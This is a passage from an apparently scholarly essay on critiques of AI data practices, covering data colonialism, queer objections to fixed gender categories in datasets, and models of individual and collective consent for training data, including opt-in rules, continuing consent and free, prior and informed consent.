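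The last feature is the ranking of knowledge. Quijano argued that colonial thought treated Europeans as the people who know and everyone else as objects of their knowledge. Ricaurte finds a similar hierarchy in three assumptions behind big data: that data reflect reality, that analysing data produces the most valuable and accurate knowledge, and that the results lead to better decisions. These assumptions leave no place for a First Nations rule about who may see a photograph of a dead relative. The rule is arguably the most important knowledge about the photograph, but a dataset builder who relies on captions and beauty scores won't find it.

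### Where the versions differ

Couldry and Mejias make the most ambitious claim. Their *data colonialism* thesis holds that appropriating human life as data continues the colonial appropriation of land and labour. Jim Thatcher and colleagues had used the term as a metaphor in 2016, but Couldry and Mejias mean it literally, calling data extraction a new landgrab "on a par with" the original one. Wealth from colonies and slave plantations helped to build industrial capitalism, and they expect the data grab to lay the foundations for whatever capitalism becomes next.

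Their definition applies wherever somebody converts an aspect of life into data to profit from it, whether in Lagos or in Ohio. They contrast this with two narrower theories. Kwet's "digital colonialism" is about American technology companies extending an older economic imperialism in the Global South, particularly southern Africa. Mirca Madianou's "technocolonialism" is about humanitarian agencies from rich countries gathering data on refugees and other people in need.

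Ricaurte shares much of the data colonialism thesis but begins with knowledge. She focuses on a way of thinking that turns everything into a source of data, including rivers, roads and energy networks as well as people. This gives her a distinctive objection to the popular proposal to pay individuals for the data they contribute. She argues that payment would complete the submission of human life to corporate interests, since it accepts that everything is for sale. A Kenyan data worker who could use the money may find this argument too abstract.

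In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac focus more on what algorithms do than on who owns the data. They use the term *algorithmic coloniality* for the ways automated systems reproduce colonial patterns, and sort cases into three groups. *Oppression* covers systems that keep one group below another, such as predictive policing. *Exploitation* covers low-paid labelling work and the testing of unfinished tools on people with little protection, including software that New Zealand's government aimed at Māori families in child welfare cases. *Dispossession* covers rules that concentrate assets and rights in a few hands.

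They are also the most open about the limits of their theory. They warn that talk of centres and peripheries can reduce real lives to "West and the rest", and that theorists can end up speaking for the oppressed. Their first remedy is a *critical technical practice*, in which researchers question their own assumptions as they build a system instead of sending the finished product to an ethics review. This relies on people inside companies such as DeepMind, where two of them worked.

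Muldoon and Wu describe data collection as one stage in a *colonial supply chain*. They borrow Quijano's "colonial matrix of power", his term for the four kinds of control that colonial powers sought, and focus on two of them, control of the economy and of knowledge. They argue that AI companies keep stable, well-paid jobs in Western technology hubs and send precarious and sometimes dangerous work to poorer countries, while the profits go to the West. They also argue that engineers present the values built into the product as universal.

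The journalist Karen Hao has brought the comparison to the widest audience. Her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, mainly a history of OpenAI, treats AI companies themselves as empires. Hao argues that they claim resources that are not theirs, such as the work of writers and artists, and exploit labour around the world. They also employ or fund so many AI researchers that they influence what the public learns about the technology, and each says it must win because a worse empire might win instead. Hao acknowledges that the companies do not practise the open brutality of historical empires.

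These critics would treat the same photograph differently. If a German non-profit indexes a photograph of a family in Ohio for AI training, Couldry and Mejias can call that colonial for the same reason they would if the family lived in Perth. Muldoon and Wu would have much less to say about it, unless somebody in Nairobi had to label the photograph for two dollars an hour. Hao would ask which company trained on it and how much power the company gained by doing so.

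The versions also imply different remedies. *Making data colonialism liveable* (Couldry and Mejias, 2019) called for a new legal and regulatory order that would make the injustices of the system "liveable". Five years later, Couldry and Mejias sounded less hopeful about law, telling D'Alton that regulation has a role but is unlikely ever to be enough. European privacy law relies on consent, they said, and companies often obtain consent through market pressure. The European Union's newer laws try to make data and AI markets fairer but leave the extraction in place.

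### What does copying take away?

A farmer who loses land can no longer farm it, but the family in Perth still has its photograph. Economists would call data *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use does not prevent another's. If they are right, the word "landgrab" seems to describe a loss that has not happened.

Copying can dispossess people if the copy competes with them, as happened with Brazilian rubber. In 1876 the Englishman Henry Wickham shipped about 70,000 rubber seeds from Brazil to Kew Gardens in London, and their descendants stocked British plantations in Asia. Brazil kept all its rubber trees but lost most of the world market within about forty years. An illustrator whose drawings train an image generator may be in a similar position. Brazil was already independent in 1876, so the example also suggests that this kind of taking does not need formal colonial rule.

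The family, by contrast, had no market to lose. It lost some control over who sees its children and what strangers do with their faces. That loss is serious, but a privacy lawyer could describe it without referring to colonialism. Copying does more damage when a community's rules restrict who may see something. If a community forbids looking at pictures of the dead during a mourning period, relatives cannot enforce that rule once thousands of strangers have copies.

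Couldry and Mejias concede that data colonialism may appear to disrupt ways of life less than historical colonialism did, though they expect its long-term effects to be fundamental. Nobody has yet shown that losing data does harm comparable to losing land, which destroyed entire societies within a generation.

### Violence and land

Segura and Waisbord object that data extraction lacks colonialism's brutal physical violence. Couldry and Mejias agree that violence plays a smaller part today. But they argue that colonial methods always varied, and that rulers gradually replaced physical violence with other means, including law and supposedly scientific data collection. They see the core of colonialism as a belief that a few people are entitled to the world's resources.

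The historical part of this reply is weaker than it looks. Colonial courts and census takers did rule without constant bloodshed, but soldiers backed them, and the people they ruled knew it. No such threat backs a cookie banner. When Couldry and Mejias told D’Alton that the new order rests on "force, rather than choice", they were using the word "force" very loosely. The part about entitlement is better. It makes data extraction colonial by definition, which is a legitimate choice, provided nobody uses the horror of colonial massacres to make scraping sound worse than it is.

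Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang would object even to careful versions of the comparison. In their 2012 essay *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor*, they argue that decolonisation means giving Indigenous peoples back their land and life, and is not a general word for improving schools or societies. They think the looser use does harm because it lets settlers feel they are on the right side while keeping the land. They call such manoeuvres "settler moves to innocence".

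*Decolonial AI* answers a similar worry by distinguishing territorial decolonisation, which dissolves colonial rule, from structural decolonisation, which undoes its effects on language, economics and thought. Mohamed, Png and Isaac are concerned with the second. Tuck and Yang would be unlikely to accept this, since they object to giving decolonisation a second meaning that doesn't require returning land. Couldry and Mejias insist that colonial extraction through data is real and not a metaphor, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a campaign that ends with better data rules returns no land even if the extraction is literally colonial.

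Tuck and Yang seem to be right to object to loose uses of the verb "decolonise". A laboratory that checks its model for bias has not decolonised anything, and could accurately say that it checks for bias. Some scholars in the field share this concern. *Against decolonial reductionism* warns against the fashion for merely evoking decolonial ideas, and draws on Mignolo's view that decoloniality is something people do. The objection has less force against calling a practice colonial, because someone can say that a practice has colonial features without claiming that fixing it would settle a land claim. Data about territory, such as maps of sacred sites, may also matter to some Indigenous peoples' land claims.

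### Knowledge, China and users who like their phones

Other objections come from people who sympathise with the comparison. The international relations scholar Densua Mumford argues that the theory of data colonialism neglects the central decolonial insight that Europe presented its own knowledge as universal and used that claim to justify conquest. Muldoon and Wu try to fill this gap. The criticism matters in practice because a strict privacy law or a national data agency might remedy the taking of data but would not change whose knowledge counts.

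Couldry and Mejias do discuss knowledge, describing "epistemic violence" (the suppression of other ways of knowing) as central to the decolonial turn. But their definition of data colonialism is about extraction for profit, so Mumford has a point about emphasis. The criticism does not apply to Ricaurte, who made knowledge her subject from the start.

Couldry and Mejias say that data colonialism has two poles, China and the West. *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* objects that this account treats colonialism as a fixed essence, cut off from its history, and misreads China in particular. European powers and Japan seized territory and privileges from China in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Chinese technology companies cannot have inherited the advantages of a Western empire, so whatever drives them to collect so much data probably also explains part of why Silicon Valley companies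 do.

Governments and companies also collect data from people in their own countries. Kenya's biometric identity scheme, Huduma Namba, was a project of the Kenyan state. Ricaurte explains such cases as *internal colonisation*, a concept she takes from the Mexican sociologist Pablo González Casanova. On this view, officials, technocrats and academics in a former colony can adopt the dominant way of thinking about data and impose it on their own people. The concept fairly describes how some elites behave, but it also makes the theory very difficult to refute, because foreign and domestic data collection both count as colonial.

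The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whose work Couldry and Mejias discuss, describes a similar mistake, treating every unequal relation between countries as colonial, as the "neocolonialism pitfall." *Critiques of Data Colonialism* adds that the concept can obscure the difference between Western consumers and the people who produce data for wages in post-colonial states. For example, a shopper in Ohio and a content moderator in Nairobi both give something to technology companies, but only the moderator has to watch footage of killings to pay the rent. Valente and Grohmann (2024), in *Critical data studies with Latin America*, suggest going beyond data colonialism by returning to the region's long tradition of thought about dependence, which researchers can use to examine what a particular country depends on and why.

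Arora objects that theories focused only on extraction leave out what young people in poorer countries invent and enjoy online. Her 2019 book *The Next Billion Users* describes how they use the internet much as young people do elsewhere, for entertainment, romance and friendship. Casilli makes a similar objection from within decolonial scholarship. He says crude talk of data colonialism is itself "orientalist", because it presents formerly colonised countries as places where nobody acts and nothing changes.

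People can be exploited even when they are creative and hopeful. Indians under British rule made excellent use of railways and printing presses, and some printed newspapers demanding independence, but this did not make British rule fair. Arora's point still affects the remedy, because if most users in a country want more and better technology, a movement that proposes refusing technology is not offering what they asked for.

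### A failed attempt to decolonise AI

Tironi and Albornoz (2025) report in *Decolonizing AI?* on a design exercise that drew on Latin America to decolonise how people imagine AI. The exercise failed, as they acknowledge in the subtitle. Tironi (2025) describes a workshop in Santiago in *Desconocer para reimaginar* that is very probably the same exercise.

About ten people who worked in smart cities, AI and telecommunications met at a Chilean university's innovation centre. The organisers asked them to imagine that the government wanted local representations of AI, and to consider what a "Chilean" AI would look like. The participants wrote prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator, and noticed at once that it worked best in English. Some had to use a translation program first. One said that this was already a bias against finding more Chilean images.

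Their first prompt nevertheless included "hub", "network", "data stream", "patterns" and "cyberpunk", and Midjourney produced four pictures of the familiar kind, full of glowing connections. The organisers concluded that the group needed better critical tools. They introduced *technodiversity*, the philosopher Yuk Hui's idea that different cultures can have different technologies, not just different uses of the same one. They also showed the group an abacus-like Mesoamerican counting device, the Inca system of recording information in knotted cords, and Chile's own Cybersyn project.

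The conversation changed more than the pictures did. Participants now talked about collective intelligence, parks and an AI closer to nature. Midjourney's new images felt more ecological and collaborative, but networks and data streams still dominated them. One participant suggested that Latin America's contribution to AI might be its natural resources, which echoes the role colonial powers gave the region as a supplier of raw materials.

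Tironi partly blames the software, which he believes was trained mostly on standardised, English-language image collections. That training cannot explain the first round, in which the participants chose the word "cyberpunk" themselves. Their professions probably mattered too, and the organisers had expected a strongly technological outlook. A second group drawing by hand, or a group of farmers or schoolteachers using Midjourney, would have helped to separate these causes. With about ten people and no comparison group, the workshop provides little evidence about Chileans in general, and it tested imagination rather than data collection.

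The workshop's organisers started from the premise that AI is a colonial technology, and Tironi wonders whether this closed off other possibilities. One participant had said that AI could improve city decisions that people now make politically or by intuition. Another thought it unreasonable to expect a thing made of numbers to be anything else. Both knew something about AI, but the workshop's plan left room for their opinions only as failures of imagination. Tironi and Albornoz conclude that expert language can silence the critical practices of the people it is supposed to help. Tironi says a second workshop should not begin by assuming AI needs decolonising.

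### What simpler explanations leave out

Monopoly, weak privacy law and ordinary exploitation explain much of what decolonial critics object to, and most readers already accept that all three exist. The colonial comparison is useful only if it explains something these three do not.

Market power explains why nobody can bargain with Facebook, as Couldry and Mejias themselves tell D'Alton when they say that platforms form a *monopsony*, a market with only a handful of buyers. But LAION is a small non-profit with no such power, and the families in its dataset had no more say than Facebook's users. LAION and Facebook both assumed that they could use whatever material was within reach. The comparison with *terra nullius* is useful because it identifies that assumption and makes it look strange, but it does not show where the assumption came from. Many engineers would trace it to search engines,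 which had been copying web pages since the 1990s with most people's approval.

Weak privacy law explains why Cambridge Analytica liked working in Kenya and Nigeria. It does not explain LAION's data collection, because LAION is based in Germany, which has some of the strictest privacy rules in the world. Privacy law also protects individuals, so it does not cover a people's collective rules about its dead or its sacred places. The colonial comparison explains why such rules are missing from the law in a country like Australia. The settlers who wrote its laws did not recognise Indigenous authority over land, let alone over pictures.

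Colonial history helps to explain where data work goes and why it is cheap there, even if the managers who send it are thinking only about costs. Exploitation is the strongest alternative explanation, since any company that wants cheap labour will look for poor people, with or without colonial attitudes. But labelling and moderating English-language material cheaply requires workers who are both poor and fluent in English, and colonial rule is a large part of the reason that Kenya has so many of them. The same is true of the Philippines, a former American colony and another centre of content moderation. *Decolonial AI* also cites economic research that links present-day inequality to past colonial activity.

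This favours the narrower versions of the argument. Muldoon and Wu's account of the AI supply chain depends only on the claim that colonial rule left an unequal world that AI companies now use and reinforce, and the location of the work supports that claim. Couldry and Mejias's argument also depends on the claim that turning life into data is a new colonialism wherever it happens. For the family in Ohio, that further claim adds little to the objections a privacy lawyer or competition regulator could already raise.

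## Queer arguments about categories, visibility and refusal

Queer critics argue that gender and sexuality are often fluid, multiple or dependent on context, while most datasets hold one fixed value per person, and that people get hurt when institutions act on that value. They object to the question used to collect the data, because some people have no true answer to it. A company could comply with privacy and competition law and still ask such a question.

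### What fixed categories miss

Guyan (2025), in *Rainbow Trap*, discusses a study of a large British household survey in which 5.99 percent of people changed how they recorded their sexual orientation over about six years. Most of them moved to or from "prefer not to say", which may only reflect how much they trusted the survey. About 2 percent of all respondents switched between heterosexual and LGBT categories or from one LGBT category to another. That is probably still a large share of the people who ever ticked an LGBT box, since they are a small minority of the population.

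Change in sexual orientation looks more common over a lifetime. In a survey summarised in the National Center for Lesbian Rights' *Sexuality changes over a lifetime*, one in three respondents said their orientation had changed. Lesbian was the most common orientation among respondents, so the figure is weak evidence about the general public.

Answers also depend on who is asking. The historian Kit Heyam told specialists at a British gender clinic "a version of the truth" that matched what they expected to hear, because the clinic might have refused treatment after hearing an unusual story. Guyan also gives the older example of Harry Benjamin, a doctor who published the signs he looked for before approving surgery for transgender patients. Patients passed his book around and described the same signs to their doctors, and researchers took several years to notice. A model trained on those clinics'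 files would have learned Benjamin's expectations rather than anything reliable about his patients.

People's occupations are also fluid and multiple, but few people object when a census asks about them. A category that simplifies does little harm until an institution uses it to decide something important. In the late 1980s the US Centers for Disease Control defined AIDS by symptoms that were more common in men. Dying women could not get the diagnosis, or the disability benefits that depended on it, until campaigning by the activist group ACT UP pushed the agency to widen its definition in 1993. ACT UP wanted the category to include women, which is hard to reconcile with the view that queer politics must oppose all categories.

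### A form with four boxes

A form that asks for a person's gender might allow only one tick, next to "male", "female", "transgender" or "non-binary". Guyan found a worse, real form from an American university that offered "Male", "Female" and "LGBTQiA+".

A transgender man is a man whom doctors recorded as female at birth, so two of the four boxes, "male" and "transgender", apply to him. If he ticks "male", the dataset doesn't record that he is transgender. If he ticks "transgender", it doesn't record that he is a man, and it groups him with transgender women.

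Suppose ten transgender men fill in the form, and the dataset's other fields describe them all in much the same way. Six tick "male" and four tick "transgender". A developer then trains a model to predict the box from the other fields. For an eleventh man like them, a well-trained model will give "male" a probability of about 60 percent and "transgender" about 40 percent. Both answers are correct, so the split reflects how people cope with a bad form, not uncertainty about the man. Because the boxes exclude each other, the model's probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Any evidence that he is transgender therefore counts as evidence that he is not male, even if nobody involved believes that.

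The form also hides the model's mistakes. If the developer checks the error rate for each box, errors about the six men who ticked "male" are lost in the average for everyone who ticked it. A hospital that used the same field to send cervical screening invitations would miss those six, though some of them may need screening. The *Do No Harm Guide*, which advises researchers who collect this kind of data, warns that sex, gender and gender identity are not interchangeable.

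Part of the queer critique is a complaint about badly designed forms, which are easy to fix. San José State University's *Survey Data Collection* recommends a list that includes "man", "trans man" and "transgender" and lets people tick as many as they like, write in their own answer or decline to answer. A developer could then train a separate yes-or-no prediction for each identity, so that a higher probability for one would no longer force down the others.

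But more gender options on the form would not have helped Toby P., a transgender man in Colorado whose story appears in Waldman (2023), *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State*. After Toby was seriously injured at work, his employer ticked "Female" on the compensation form, which matched his personnel file. The state's fraud-detection system compared the form with other government databases, most of which listed him as "male", and denied the claim. After seven months, twenty-five phone calls and sixteen refiled forms, he still had not received any money. This explanation for the denial is Toby's own, from a telephone interview, but it is plausible. The system was built on the assumption that a person's gender is the same in every record for life, so a form marked "transgender man" would also have conflicted with databases that listed him as "male".

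Correcting records one at a time is also hard. Real Life's *Counting the Countless* describes a person who gets a doctor's letter to prove they are transgender, uses it to get a new identity card, and then finds that the name on their bank account no longer exists.

### The visibility dilemma

A system may not work for people who are missing from its data. The design scholar Sasha Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary, set off a body scanner at Detroit's airport because their body matched neither the scanner's male model nor its female one. Staff pulled them aside for a physical search. More images of transgender and nonbinary people might have prevented this, but someone would have had to collect detailed pictures of their bodies, which a security agency might then have held.

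Queer people have reason to worry that data about them will be used against them. The 19th (2023), an American news site, points to the pink triangles that Nazi Germany used to mark gay men and the outing of gay people by the House Un-American Activities Committee. It also reports that politicians now cite data on transgender Americans to support laws restricting transgender people's rights. Records that officials collect for ordinary reasons can be dangerous too. The Nazis later used population registers in Germany, Poland and the Netherlands to find Jewish and Romani people.

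AI makes the dilemma sharper because the same label can serve both purposes. To test whether a speech recogniser works as well for transgender speakers as for others, a developer needs recordings labelled by whether the speaker is transgender. Someone else could use the same recordings to train a system to detect transgender speakers. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (2026) warns that categorising queer voices could make it possible to identify people's gender or sexuality automatically from how they sound.

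Some people respond by staying out of the data. The research institute Data & Society calls this "a kind of strategic invisibility" in its account of a discussion of the anthology *Queer Data Studies*. One chapter of the anthology, by the historian Nikita Shepard, is about gay and lesbian resistance to data gathering between 1945 and 1972. But invisibility has never protected everyone equally. Toby, for example, could not hide from a system that already held several records about him.

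### Better data, or less of it

Advocates of inclusion want more data and better questions. DataHaven, which publishes data on Connecticut, argues that policymakers and activists urgently need figures on LGBTQ people as hostile laws multiply. Health statistics support this position. In an English survey of patients, lesbian, gay and bisexual people were more than twice as likely as heterosexuals to report long-term physical and mental health problems, and for bisexual women the odds were more than four times as high. Researchers could find this gap only because the survey asked about sexual orientation.

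Hoffmann (2020), in *Terms of inclusion*, is much less hopeful. She points out that when Facebook expanded its gender options from two to 56 in 2014, it also created new possibilities for targeted advertising. Her main objection is that when a critic asks whether a company should collect some kind of data at all, the company changes the subject by promising to collect it more inclusively. She says the word "no" almost vanishes from discussions of data ethics. She makes a similar complaint about the dating app Tinder, which added gender options and filters after reports that users were harassing transgender people. She thinks this left transgender users to manage their own safety.

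Hoffmann admits that such controls can reduce harm to individuals. She draws on a selection of adverts, mission statements and conference materials, and calls her reading "open-ended and provocative" rather than definitive. Her reading does not show that transgender people would have been safer on Tinder without the new options. One of her footnotes also complicates the argument. She gives IBM's face dataset, which was balanced by skin tone, gender and age, as an example of inclusive thinking. While she was revising the article, IBM announced that it would stop working on facial recognition altogether, so talk of inclusion did not prevent refusal in that case. She says it is unclear what the decision will mean in the long term.

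Waldman later took a harder line as well, arguing that gender-nonconforming people are "seduced into participating in their own subordination" (Waldman, 2024). This may describe some people, but someone who wants an accurate passport can know exactly what the state will do with their information and still decide that the passport is worth disclosing it.

A more practical objection is that people can ignore accurate data. In *Queer AI*, Klipphahn-Karge, Koster and Morais dos Santos Bruss repeat a story from the artist Hito Steyerl about the consulting firm Booz Allen, which analysed the guests of a luxury hotel chain. The data showed many young people from the Middle East and North Africa staying in expensive rooms. The analysts dismissed this as an error, but it was true. Collecting more data would not have helped, because the analysts already had accurate data and didn't believe it.

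*Data for queer lives* (Ruberg and Ruelos, 2020) takes a position between inclusion and refusal. Ruberg and Ruelos studied the answers of 178 LGBTQ people and concluded that the usual demographic questions cannot capture the complexity of many queer lives. Data Smart Schools' *Queer data & queering data (notes on Ruberg & Ruelos 2020)* argues that adding "Other" or "X" to a binary list does not solve the problem, because some identities may be too changeable to quantify. Ruberg and Ruelos hope for data that affirm how respondents see themselves, but they find a "worrisome tension" in asking corporations and regulators to capture marginalised lives more fully.

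The NHS's standard question on sexual orientation shows how an improved list of categories can still fail people. A 2017 update dropped an option for people attracted to neither gender, so asexual patients were recorded under "other sexual orientation not listed", along with everyone else who didn't fit. The NHS has acknowledged the problem and put the category under review. Any list short enough to use will probably leave some people in a catch-all category, which is a reason to keep revising the list, but perhaps not to stop asking the question.

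### Refusal and other futures

*Refusal* means declining to take part in a data practice as a political act that also asserts another way of doing things. One version is the "right to be unreadable" that Tacheva and colleagues demand. Much of the theory behind it comes from the performance scholar José Esteban Muñoz, who did not write about AI datasets. In *Cruising Utopia* (2009), Muñoz argued that queerness is not yet here. He rejected what he called "straight time", in which the only possible future is heterosexual families reproducing themselves. For him, refusing the present on those terms made room for a different future.

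Muñoz also looked for evidence of queer history in gestures, rumours and other traces, because queer people often avoided leaving records that could expose them to attack. In a passage reproduced on Chapman University's *Evidence* page, he describes these traces as things left "hanging in the air like a rumor". His approach suggests that some gaps in the record are deliberate. A data scientist would call most of them missing data and might try to fill them.

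*Towards A Queer Futurity of Data* (Zeffiro, 2019) applies an argument by the queer theorist Lee Edelman to technology companies. Edelman argued that politicians defend the existing social order in the name of an imaginary Child who will inherit it. In Zeffiro's view, companies use data in a similar way. They promise that more data now will bring a better future, but the future they describe is the present with more data in it. Zeffiro calls this *reproductive data futurism*. One example is Messenger Kids, a Facebook app for children under 13. A child could join only through an adult's Facebook account, so the child's enthusiasm also kept the adult on Facebook. Another example is Google's software for schools. Where a school district requires it, pupils have few alternatives, and producing data becomes part of getting an education.

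Edelman responded by rejecting the future altogether. Zeffiro finds this too bleak and looks instead for other ways of organising data. Zeffiro says some already exist but describes none, and acknowledges that the framework is incomplete. The examples also have little to do with queer people specifically. A heterosexual parent could object to Messenger Kids for the same reasons, and might call it a privacy problem. Queer theory adds to that objection a suspicion of anyone who says only one future is worth having.

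### Can people refuse and still fight discrimination?

The strongest objection to refusal is that people who fight discrimination need numbers. Calculating that American women earned 85 percent of what men earned in 2024 required knowing workers' genders. Guyan, who does not want ever more data collected, makes the same point about sexual orientation, arguing that when a service has no data, it can look as if there is no problem.

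Data can also mislead when only some people refuse to provide it. Suppose 200 transgender people work in a city, half for hostile employers and half for friendly ones. Sixty percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second have suffered discrimination, so the true rate is 35 percent. If 20 people in the first group and 80 in the second answer a survey, and discrimination is as common among those who decline as among those who answer within each group, the survey will find a rate of 20 percent. By refusing, the people with the most reason to do so would make discrimination against them look less common than it is.

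Governments can stop collecting demographic data for their own reasons. The National Women's Law Center's *US Anti-Bias Agency Moves to End Employer Reporting* says that ending the collection of workers' race and sex data would make discrimination harder to identify and address. Declining to answer lets a worker keep some control over her information, but an agency's decision to stop asking takes away evidence she might have wanted to use.

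One reply is to let people describe themselves. Autostraddle's *Data Party! Insights into Nonbinary Readers from the 2022 Reader Survey* shows a queer publication doing this with its own readers. Its 2011 survey offered "female", "male", "transgender", "genderqueer" and "other". By 2022 the survey offered several more specific options and had added "I don't know/still figuring it out", which 5.8 percent of respondents chose. Because the options changed, the editors find it hard to compare results over time. Free-text answers make comparison harder still, since somebody has to reintroduce categories by sorting the answers into groups before counting them.

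Another reply is to measure groups without permanently labelling individuals. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, agree with queer critics that software has no authority to decide anyone's gender, but argue that guesses about gender can still measure some discrimination accurately. A name is usually the only clue to gender on a CV, so discrimination at this stage depends on the gender the recruiter assumes. Researchers could ask recruiters which gender they associate with various names, apply the answers to thousands of applications and compare how often each group gets an interview, without claiming that any particular applicant is a woman.

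Guessing gender from names works for studying what the writer Julia Serano calls *traditional sexism*, which favours men and masculinity over women and femininity. It works badly for *oppositional sexism*, which punishes people who break gender norms, because a name rarely reveals that someone is transgender or nonbinary. Dong and Wang's answer to the objection about counts therefore applies mainly to women, and much less to the people queer critics worry about most. They also think any such guessing does some harm, and would allow it only where it brings benefits that researchers cannot get by other reasonable means. Even aggregate figures can expose people in small groups, since publishing a table that shows one transgender employee in an office of twelve would probably out that person.

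A third possibility is for the community to hold the data. Autostraddle's readers may tell it things they would not tell an employer. But a reader survey misses people who don't read the site, and checking the pay that respondents report would require payroll records from their employers.

Waldman's 2023 article offers the most useful way to decide when to refuse. Under its three conditions, a government should ask for sex or gender only when it needs the answer, use the answer only to support gender-diverse people, and ask in an inclusive way. Under the first condition, Colorado had little reason to use Toby's gender to decide whether he had hurt himself at work. A study of discrimination against transgender workers would meet all three. The second is the hardest to guarantee, because a government that collects the data to help people can lose the next election, and its successor could use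 the data for other purposes.

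## Who should consent, and who should own or govern data?

Someone who answers a government survey has not agreed to whatever the next government does with the answer. AI training raises the same problem on a larger scale, because developers reuse photographs, posts and recordings that people made before the technology existed. Most critics of AI data practices want companies to at least ask permission, but they disagree about whether one person's agreement is enough and who should hold the data afterwards.

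### Why one person's agreement is not enough

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent counts only if a person gives it freely, for a specific purpose, with enough information and through a clear act. The person can withdraw it at any time. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that AI training makes almost all of these conditions hard to meet. They wrote the chapter at Hugging Face, the site where Jasper published its dataset.

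Pistilli and Trevelin's *scope problem* is that people cannot foresee what a model will do with their data. A voice actor may agree to record audiobooks, and a model trained on the recordings could later make the same voice recite hate speech or endorse a politician. They conclude that informed consent becomes impossible, which goes too far. A patient can agree to an operation without approving every cut, and an actor can agree to audiobooks while forbidding political speech. The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made deals with two AI voice companies that give actors some say over how their voices are used. The Australian families in LAION-5B could not set any limits, because nobody told them about the dataset.

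Withdrawal is harder to fix, because deleting a recording from a dataset does not reverse the changes it made to the parameters of a model already trained on it, the numbers that determine the model's output. The surest way to undo those changes is to train the model again without the recording, which can be very expensive. One cheaper technique, published in 2021, splits the training data into "shards", trains a separate small model on each and combines their answers. If 1,000 recordings sit in 20 shards of 50, withdrawing one recording means retraining one small model on the other 49. But if 50 people whose recordings are spread randomly across the shards withdraw together, the developer will on average have to retrain 18 or 19 of the 20 models, which removes most of the saving. Retraining also cannot recall what the model has already produced, which may now be in the training data of other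 models.

Data about one person can also reveal something about another. Pistilli and Trevelin retell a well-known story about the American retailer Target, which used purchases such as vitamins and unscented products to predict which customers were pregnant. A father complained about the baby adverts his teenage daughter was receiving, and later found out she was pregnant. Target's analysts had learned the pattern from women who had signed up for its baby registry. Even if the daughter had refused to join the registry, Target would still have made its prediction, because enough other women had joined.

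Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Clicks to Consensus* that people upload photographs of friends who have no account on the platform and never agreed to anything.

Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an *autonomy trap*, in which people who consent today help companies build systems that later limit their choices. For example, a lender might use someone's financial history to refuse her a loan. This problem is less specific to AI, since people have always agreed to things they later regretted.

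### Feminist models of consent

Feminists have long thought about flawed consent, largely because of sexual violence. Klein and D'Ignazio tentatively suggest adding consent to their principles for AI research. They start from FRIES, a model from the American sexual health organisation Planned Parenthood, which requires consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. Most of these criteria apply easily to data. "Enthusiastic" fits less well, since few people feel enthusiastic about a company processing their photos, but it does rule out treating silence as consent.

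Klein and D'Ignazio also report feminist objections that models like this one are too simple and too focused on the individual. Critics add that the models assume an aggressive man and a woman who acts as gatekeeper, which ignores queer relationships. Klein and D'Ignazio therefore propose "queer, collective and/or interdependent consent", but they leave open how a company would obtain it.

Ten feminist scholars, including Hoffmann, drafted the *Manifest-No*. It came out of a workshop at the University of Michigan in August 2019, according to IRWG's *Feminist Data Manifest-No* (2020). In *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO*, Cifor, Garcia and colleagues credit Latinx, Black, queer, trans and Indigenous feminist thinkers with showing that refusal can open up other futures. So in each of the 32 points, the signatories refuse one thing and commit to another.

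The Feminist Data Manifest-No rejects "coercive permissions" and commits to making "no" a real option in every online interaction. Germany's competition authority objected to a permission of this kind in 2019, ruling that Facebook had abused its dominance by making people accept tracking on other websites and apps as a condition of using Facebook. The manifesto also rejects the use of data about people in perpetuity, and commits to laying data "to rest" when it no longer serves the people it describes. In practice, every dataset would need an end date or a regular review, which very few have.

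Two of the points are in tension. The signatories adopt FRIES, which assumes that better rules can make consent meaningful, but they also refuse the colonial "ruse of consent", a phrase from the Mohawk anthropologist Audra Simpson. Simpson argues that settlers cite agreements as proof that Indigenous people were willing, which hides the force that left them little choice. The two points can be reconciled if consent under such pressure was never freely given and so fails the FRIES test, but then somebody has to judge how much pressure is too much. A Kenyan worker who sells recordings of her voice because she needs the rent is under pressure, and she might object to being told that her consent does not count.

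### Silence, renewal and the consent of a people

Suppose an archive holds 1,000 recordings, each of a different speaker of a small Indigenous language, and a company wants to train a speech recogniser on them. The archive writes to every speaker for permission. Fifty object, 300 agree, and 650 never reply because they have moved, died or lost interest.

An *opt-out* rule lets the company use every recording except those of people who object, so it gets 950. An *opt-in* rule lets it use only the recordings of people who agree, so it gets 300. Both rules protect people who object, and they differ only in how they treat the 650 who don't respond. California's privacy law relies mainly on opting out, with opt-in for children under 16, while consent under the GDPR always requires opting in. Opting out works only if people hear about the plan in time and the company respects their answer, and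 AI developers have often ignored the signals that website owners use to refuse scraping.

Opt-in has a drawback too. If the 300 people who replied are younger and more at ease with technology than the rest, the recogniser will work worse for elders.

With *continuing consent*, the company asks again when its purpose changes or a fixed period ends. If it wanted to move from recognising speech to cloning voices, it would have to write to the 300 people again. The legal scholar Bart Custers has proposed expiry dates for consent. One drawback is that the archive has to keep a record of whose voice is on each recording, with current addresses. An archive that has removed the names to protect people can't contact them to renew consent.

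None of these rules protects the language itself. If the fifty withdraw, the company can still learn the language's vocabulary, grammar and sounds from the other 950. Withdrawing would satisfy an objector who only wanted to keep her own voice out, but it would do almost nothing for one who thought outsiders should not have a machine that understands her people's conversations.

The 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples includes a standard called *free, prior and informed consent*. It addresses her worry because the right to consent belongs to a people, not to each person separately. "Free" means without coercion, and "prior" means before the project starts, with enough time for the people to decide in its own way. The company would have to seek the language community's consent before using any recording. The community could then refuse all 1,000, or agree with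 conditions, such as free use of the recogniser in its schools.

Kyi and colleagues have designed something similar for populations that are not a people with their own institutions. Organisers of a *consent assembly* would choose members by lottery to resemble the wider population, as some governments already do for citizens' assemblies on subjects such as climate policy. Members would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss the plan, and accept it, accept it with conditions or reject it. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at least 75 percent of members support, and choosing new members when the technology or the law changes.

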